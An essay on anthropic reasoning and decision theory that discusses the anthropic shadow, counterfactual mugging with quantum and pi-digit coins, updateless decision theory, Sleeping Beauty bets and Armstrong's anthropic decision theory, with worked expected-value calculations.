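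In general, if P is the probability of the event and Q the probability of surviving it, then the share of surviving histories that contain the event is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This share approaches zero as Q does, however common the event is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that nobody could survive. They think the anthropic shadow also affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars when those estimates rely mainly on records found on Earth. A search for asteroids still in orbit avoids the problem, because they are there whether or not earlier ones hit us.

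Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that survivors should raise their estimates because of it. The figure of 5.5 is calculated by assuming that the true rate is 1/2, and it measures how far the rate in a typical surviving record falls below that. A survivor doesn't know the true rate, so it has to work out which rates would make its whole record likely, including the fact that life has survived.

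Suppose a planet's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which life survived. Its inhabitants are comparing a rate of 1/2 with a rate of 1/11:

| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1/2 | Probability if the rate is 1/11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 1/11, by about 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that life survived | 0.39 | 0.099 | 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
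| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow, and the effect in the first row outweighs it. Together they favour a rate of 1/11 exactly as strongly as one head in 11 coin tosses would favour a 1/11 chance of heads. The number of eruptions is evidence about their rate. Once the inhabitants know that one eruption happened, its one-in-ten chance of being survivable cancels out, because that chance is the same whichever rate is correct.

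Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where life was never in danger. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so no anthropic shadow affects her. But both can know the same facts about Earth's history and about each other. Each also knows which of the two they are, and that doesn't make frequent eruptions more likely. So if Jill should trust Earth's record of past eruptions, Jack should too.

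Thomas says that even a record with no fatal events is evidence that they are rare, just as a thousand tails in a row is evidence that a coin rarely lands heads. He applies this to research on humanity's natural risk of extinction. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, which supports a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a yearly risk of 7 in 100,000. The researchers worried that if observers take that long to develop, they would see a past that long however high the risk was. Thomas replies that the fact that observers developed is evidence that the risk was low.

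From this record, Jill should favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. An agent that believes in an enormous number of timelines may object that some of them contain survivors whatever the rate is, so survival isn't evidence about the rate. It would then use only the second row of the table and favour the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1. But this calculation divides by the surviving weight, as the survivors-only calculation in quantum roulette does, and Jill has no reason to do that.

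## Should an agent still weigh timelines it has learned it is not in?

An agent that has seen "up" knows that it isn't on a "down" branch. It can usually ignore those branches from then on, because nothing it does will affect them. But ignoring them can be costly if somebody on those branches hands out money according to what the agent would do on its own branch.

The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). In a version with a quantum coin, an honest predictor who is almost never wrong about people tosses the coin, and heads and tails have equal weight. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for £1. On heads, the predictor gives the agent £100, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears about the game after the coin has landed tails.

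Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth:

(0.5 × £100) − (0.5 × £1) = £49.50

A policy of refusing is worth nothing. But after tails, paying just loses £1.

The predictor needn't be very accurate. If its predictions are right only 51% of the time, paying is worth £25 and refusing £24.50. No signal has to pass between the branches either. The predictor can study the agent before the toss, and its prediction then matches the agent's choice for the same reason that two calculators of the same model give the same answer to a sum.

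### Who pays?

An agent that updates on the result and counts only what its act causes will refuse to pay, because handing over £1 on tails can't cause a payment on heads. This is true whether or not a heads branch exists. An updateless agent pays in both cases, because it keeps to the plan that had the highest value before the toss.

Some agents pay only if the heads branch is real. Suppose an agent updates on tails, but it cares about its counterparts on every branch and treats its own choice as evidence of what the predictor has predicted. If many worlds is true, paying is a sign that its counterpart gets £100, so it is worth £49.50 over both branches. If there is a single history, the agent has no counterpart and just loses £1. With a credence of 0.3 in many worlds, paying is worth:

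(0.3 × £49.50) − (0.7 × £1) = £14.15

This agent should pay unless its credence in many worlds is below about 2%.

| Agent | Single history | Many worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Updates and counts only what its act causes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Updates, counts correlations and cares about every real branch | Refuses | Pays |
| Updateless | Pays | Pays |

LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that an agent following evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, will refuse. This is true of an agent who is sure there is only one history or who cares only about its own branch, but not of the agent in the middle row.

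In Carroll's philanthropist example, your counterpart got the million whatever you did, so you could keep your dollar. Here your counterpart gets the £100 only if you are someone who pays. One-timeline and all-timelines reasoning can therefore lead to different choices, even for an agent that only adds up money, weighted by branch.

To exclude this reason for paying, Nesov stipulates in a postscript that the coin lands the same way on nearly all branches by weight, so almost nobody receives the reward. He asks whether an agent should pay even when the benefit exists only in a history that never happened.

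### Reasons to keep to a plan

An agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract under which it loses £10 if it ever refuses the predictor. If the coin landed tails, it would then pay £1 to avoid losing £10. Since the predictor would take the contract into account, signing it is worth £49.50. Nesov argues that an agent that would want such a contract has a reason to behave as if it had signed one.

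Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, made this into a general method, later called updateless decision theory. The agent starts with a list of worlds and a weight for each. When it observes something, it works out what would happen in all the worlds if it gave each possible response to that observation. It then picks the response with the best weighted total. The agent uses the observation to identify which choice it is making, but it still includes every world in the total.

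In ordinary cases, an agent that still weighs timelines it has ruled out behaves the same way as one that updates. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. An agent draws them one at a time without replacement and scores points for predicting each colour accurately. The best policy assigns red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 on the second. An agent that updates uses the same numbers. They agree because what the agent predicts after a red ball has no effect on its score in the cases where the first ball is white.

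A symmetrical version of the mugging makes planning ahead look more attractive, but it doesn't show that the agent should refuse to update. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for £1, and then pays £100 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gets £99 on either result, while one that always refuses gets nothing, so nobody has to give up money for another timeline's benefit. An agent that updates on the result can treat its willingness to pay now as evidence that it would also have paid on the other result, and so expect the £100 on its own timeline.

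The best policy also depends on which predictors the agent expects to meet. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a rival who rewards people for refusing the mugger. Suppose the rival's reward is also £100, and the agent will meet the rival with probability q and the mugger otherwise. Paying the mugger is then worth 49.5 × (1 − q) as a policy and refusing is worth 100 × q, so refusing is better if q is above about one third. An updateless agent that meets the mugger still has to consider the rival, because the rival's reward depends on how the agent responds to the mugger.

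Another commenter gives a more familiar case. A lottery has two tickets left, each costing $100, and one wins $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, picks the loser and asks for his $100 back. Many people would feel they owed him the money. But Bob will still be your neighbour tomorrow, and you may want more favours from him. These ordinary reasons for paying don't apply in Nesov's story, because the predictor will never come back.

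### Reasons to update

An agent can fare well without having chosen rationally. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, discusses two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Schwarz thinks an agent who can see what is in both boxes should take both, since it is certain to get $1,000 more by doing so. Most people who take both leave with only $1,000, while almost everyone who takes only the second box leaves with $1 million. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality. One could likewise say that the mugger rewards people for being willing to throw away £1, which doesn't make it sensible to throw it away.

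DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (evidential decision theory), accepts part of the argument for planning, agreeing that an agent that can bind itself before the toss should do so. But if the agent finds itself in the problem after the coin has landed tails, it should refuse, because it can choose only among the acts available to it, and binding itself in advance is no longer one of them. DiGiovanni adds that the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist".

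This is a good reason to refuse if there is only one history, because the agent may wish it had signed a contract but hasn't signed one. With a quantum coin, whether the reason holds depends on whether many worlds is true. If it is, the heads branch exists, and somebody on it either is or isn't £100 richer. An evidential agent that cares about that person should pay, even by DiGiovanni's standard.

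A defender of planning can reply that an agent's decisions should serve a shared purpose. If the agent on tails saves £1 and thereby costs its heads self £100, the two selves are working against each other. But this assumes that they want the same thing. If each self wants only that there be more money in its own actual world, the toss determines which world each cares about, and their interests differ much as two strangers' do. Refusing to pay isn't incoherent for such an agent, though it would be for one that always cared about the total across both results.

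### A coin made from a digit of pi

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor asks for money if the digit is even and would have given a reward if it were odd. The digit is 8, but an agent that hasn't calculated it may give odd and even a probability of 1/2 each. With the same stakes as before, a policy of paying would again look worth £49.50 to that agent.

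But there is no branch on which the digit is odd. The agent that pays for the sake of its real counterparts should therefore refuse, even if it is certain that many worlds exist. An updateless agent pays if it fixed its weights before it learned the digit.

It isn't obvious what the predictor is predicting in this case. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done had the digit been even. Nesov treats the agent as a program with a part that calculates the digit. The predictor replaces that part's result with "even" and runs the rest of the program.

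In the comments, Dai objects that there is no objective answer to what somebody would do if a mathematical truth were false, because the result depends on how the predictor alters the program. With an ordinary coin, the predictor can tell the agent "the coin landed tails" and see what it does. Dai asks whether Nesov would also pay if the condition were that zero is even. Nesov thinks the difference is one of degree, because the predictor can change the 10,000th digit of pi without affecting much else in the agent's mind, whereas changing whether zero is even would disrupt much of the agent's arithmetic.

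Dai later suggests a less exotic reason to pay. An agent that calculates "even" can't tell whether the digit really is even or whether it is the altered copy that the predictor is running. It should therefore act as if it didn't know the digit. This reason doesn't require it to value an impossible world, but it does require it to estimate how likely it is to be a copy, which can go wrong. Suppose the predictor asks for £101, offers only £100, and runs two copies to make the prediction. The policy of paying is then worth −£0.50. But if the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either copy or the original, it values paying at:

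(2/3 × £100) − (1/3 × £101) = £33

It pays because it counts two copies, although together they bring about only one reward.

The post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers an updateless agent that agrees to pay before calculating the digit. It seems that the agent must still pay even when the digit's being even is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It would need fixed "logical degrees of caring" about worlds that mathematics rules out. One commenter replies that an agent can't care about a false statement, since the statement describes a gap in the agent's knowledge and not a place where anything happens.

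That seems right. A counterpart on a heads branch can spend £100, but nobody can spend the £100 from a world where an even digit is odd. An agent that hasn't yet calculated the digit still has a good reason to sign a contract, because for all it knows the reward will be real. If it learns the digit without having signed one, it has less reason to pay than it would with a quantum coin.

Someone in the comments also suggests that the predictor toss a coin to decide whether to charge the agent on even or odd digits. If the coin is a quantum device and many worlds is true, there is a branch where the digit is still 8 and the agent gets its £100.

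### Using the same weight twice

Correlated choices across branches usually make no difference to what an agent should do. If the agent's counterparts on other branches face the same decision about insurance, the agent's choice is evidence of theirs, but each policy protects only the house on its own branch. Counting the other branches therefore increases the total gains and losses in the same proportion.

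However, the agent can go wrong if it doesn't know how much weight its counterparts have. DiGiovanni discusses an example from the researcher Paul Christiano about a calculator that is 99% reliable. Suppose quantum noise makes the calculator show the wrong answer on branches with a weight of 0.01. The agent thinks an unknown digit has a 1/2 probability of being even. It asks the calculator whether the digit is even, and the calculator shows "even". Someone then offers the agent a bet that wins £1 if the digit is even and loses £1,000 if it is odd.

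The agent's updated credence in "even" is 0.99. If the digit is even, its counterparts who see "even" and accept the bet have a weight of 0.99. If it is odd, they have a weight of only 0.01. An agent that updates and then also multiplies by these weights gets:

(0.99 × 0.99 × £1) − (0.01 × 0.01 × £1,000) = £0.88

It accepts. But the policy of betting whenever the calculator shows "even" was a bad one before the agent looked:

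(0.5 × 0.99 × £1) − (0.5 × 0.01 × £1,000) = −£4.51

The agent has used the calculator's reliability twice, as evidence about the digit and as a measure of how many of its counterparts will win. It can avoid this by updating and considering only its own timeline, which makes the bet worth −£9.01, or by adding up the results on every branch without updating, as in the calculation above. Both methods lead it to decline, and −£9.01 is exactly twice the total from the second method because the agent had a 1/2 chance of seeing "even". So in a case like this, an agent has a reason not to combine updating with considering all timelines.

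Beauty can make the same mistake. In a bet that DiGiovanni takes from a 2010 paper by Briggs, here with round numbers, Beauty can win £17 on heads or lose £14 on tails. She accepts on Sunday, because the bet is worth £1.50. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a second bet that loses £19 on heads and wins £6 on tails. If her credence in tails is 2/3 and she takes into account that she will accept on both wakings, she values it at:

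(2/3 × £12) − (1/3 × £19) = £1.67

She accepts again. On heads she has now won £17 and lost £19, and on tails she has lost £14 and won £12, so she is £2 poorer either way.

DiGiovanni replies that on Sunday Beauty would commit herself to taking only the first bet, but that if she couldn't commit, and now wakes up believing that tails is more likely, she should take the second. He also argues that agents who don't update in this way can suffer sure losses too, if their choices match those of people in slightly different situations. He finds it odd to adjust beliefs about a coin to suit a theory of choice or a concern for other people.

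The last point is persuasive as a claim about belief. But Beauty can keep her credence of 2/3 and still avoid the loss by not counting both wakings when she values the bet. The second bet is then worth (2/3 × £6) − (1/3 × £19) = −£2.33, so she declines it. DiGiovanni's defence works only for someone who already accepts that she must count both wakings.

### What Beauty will pay for a ticket

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), Armstrong tries to settle such bets without deciding what Beauty should believe when she wakes. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and Armstrong asks what is the highest price she should pay for it.

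Suppose the price is £x. On Sunday, Beauty knows that she will buy one losing ticket on heads and two winning tickets on tails. If she wants to maximise the total gain over all her wakings, the plan of buying is worth:

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive as long as x is below 2/3. If she instead wants to maximise the average gain per waking, the two winning tickets count as one:

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

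Beauty should then pay at most 1/2. Both calculations use only one probability, the coin's 1/2, so she never has to say how likely it is that today is Monday, or how likely tails is now that she has woken up.

Armstrong assumes that she can commit her later selves to a plan, provided they remember it and share her preferences. If the experiment creates people who didn't exist on Sunday, he adds the principle that how a problem came about doesn't matter when the people, choices and results are the same. The new people should therefore decide as if an earlier self had made the plan.

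Selfish agents need a further principle, that only the possible joint decisions and their results for each person matter. The price also depends on what selfishness means. Armstrong imagines two people who are identical except for their names, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On tails both exist, and on heads only one of them does, with equal probability. If Beauty cares only about the person called Sleeping Beauty, she loses nothing when Snow White is the one who exists on heads:

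½ × (1 − x) − ¼ × x = ½ − 3x/4

Her limit is again 2/3. If she instead identifies with whoever exists on heads, it is 1/2.

An agent that cares about the average over everyone, including bystanders, has a limit between these. With ten other people it is about £0.65, and with nobody else it is £0.50. Armstrong compares this with the self-sampling assumption, whose probabilities depend on who is in the reference class.

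The method also separates waking twice from splitting. Suppose that tails doesn't wake Beauty twice but splits into two branches of equal weight, each with one waking. Even if she adds up every gain by weight, the plan is worth:

(¼ + ¼) × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

She will pay at most 1/2, because the split hasn't added any weight.

Real counterparts on different branches are rarely identical, so Armstrong extends the theory to agents who may reason differently. They look for a statement about their joint decisions that becomes true if they all believe it. Suppose two similar agents can each cooperate with or betray the other. If both believe "we will choose alike", both will prefer to cooperate, and the belief is true. If both believe "we will choose oppositely", they will reason the same way and choose alike, so the belief is false. Under the theory, agents should rely on beliefs that make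 themselves true when dealing with anyone who would do the same. Armstrong admits that the theory is incomplete when agents have different interests, because they must first agree on how to divide what they gain.

### Do the prices reveal a belief?

Armstrong points out that nobody can work out Beauty's probabilities from the price she pays. It also depends on whether she takes responsibility for both purchases on tails or only for the one in front of her:

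| Credence in tails on waking | Highest price if she counts one purchase | Highest price if she counts both |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

A price of 2/3 could come from either credence. (The price of 4/5 involves the same double counting as the calculator bet, and from Sunday's point of view it loses £0.20 on average.)

The same is true of bets on the number of timelines. Suppose two theories are equally probable, the first with one copy of the agent and the second with a thousand, and a ticket pays £1 if the second is true. An agent that adds up gains over all copies will pay up to 1,000/1,001 of a pound for the ticket. It may still think the theories equally probable, and pay this much because a thousand copies would win if the second is true. An observer might mistake it for an agent that accepts the self-indication assumption and is therefore almost certain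 of the second theory.

In general, an agent's choice of bets depends on probability multiplied by value, so doubling the first and halving the second changes no choice. In the original detector bet, one agent might have a credence of 0.9 in "up" and care equally about how it fares on either reading. Another might have a credence of 1/2 and care nine times as much about how it fares on "up" as on the other reading. Both would accept and decline the same bets. Greaves's agent, which has no uncertainty and cares about its successors in proportion to their weights, would also make the same choices.

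Betting can still reveal an agent's probabilities if we already know what it cares about, but it is hard to find a prize that the agent values equally in every outcome. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) gives the example of a bet on hyperinflation, where a ten-dollar prize would be worth very little if the agent won.

Matolcsi also tries paying Beauty in chocolate. Each time she wakes, she can choose a piece that she gets if the coin landed heads, or one that she gets if a random number generator comes up with probability p. The value of p at which she doesn't mind which she chooses should be her probability of heads. If two forgotten pieces of chocolate are twice as good as one, p is 1/3. But suppose she thinks that having the same experience twice, with no memory of the first, is no better than having it once. She then compares her chances of getting at least one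 piece:

½ = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − (1 − p)²)

The solution is about 0.382, not the usual 1/2 or 1/3. The cleanest prize Matolcsi considers for the bet is a happy planet appearing somewhere far away, which gives 1/3 again. Even this prize fails for a bet on how many alien civilisations there are, because one more happy planet may matter less in a crowded universe. He still uses probabilities for rain and inflation, but when someone raises Sleeping Beauty, he asks which bet they have in mind.

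### Probability as a degree of care

If choices reveal only the product of probability and value, perhaps the weight of a possible world is itself a kind of value. Dai proposed this in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), where he compares four answers to what the weights measure:

| What exists | What the weight measures |
|---|---|
| Only one possible world | How strongly the agent believes that it is the real one |
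| All possible worlds | How strongly the agent believes that it is in that one |
| All possible worlds, some more real than others | How real the world is |
| All possible worlds | How much the agent cares about it |

Dai objects that the first three make the starting weights arbitrary. Before an agent has observed anything, its weights should express complete ignorance, but any set of weights already contains some information. In Solomonoff induction, for example, the weights depend on the choice of programming language. He leans towards the last answer because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. That answer also suits updateless decision theory, since seeing the coin land tails needn't make an agent care less about what happens on heads.

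A commenter replied that on this view one could care only about worlds where everything turns out well, and asked why anyone should bother with simple, law-governed worlds, where wishing for money doesn't produce any. Dai answered that people don't care only about lucky worlds, and that they can't choose what to care about for convenience. He asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds were real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, he said, they already cared more about worlds with simple laws. The commenter called this a good point, but still thought there was a further question about what they would actually experience.

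The discussion *Terminal and instrumental beliefs* raises a related problem. If someone cares only about universes where God exists, do they thereby believe in God with probability 1? What would that mean if their own universe has no God? One reply is that beliefs and values are made of the same kind of stuff, but the person asking still found this puzzling. *What does probability really mean?* (2022) reports that many people on the forum seem to prefer this view, though its writer has reservations.

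The view that an agent's weights are values is most plausible for branches of a quantum state that the agent knows, where, as Greaves argues, the agent may have nothing to be uncertain about. It is less plausible for rival theories of physics. If there is only one history, an agent that gives collapse theories no weight is mistaken about the world, even if it calls its weights values. The view is hardly plausible for the digits of pi, since someone who bets that an even digit is odd will lose on every branch.

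An agent can choose between bets using only the product of its credence and its degree of care, but it has to separate the two if its values change. Suppose it has been giving "down" a weight of 0.1 and then decides that it has cared too little about people on low-weight branches. If the 0.1 was a degree of care, it should raise the number. If it was a credence, it should keep the number and check whether it has been treating those people's losses as smaller than they are.
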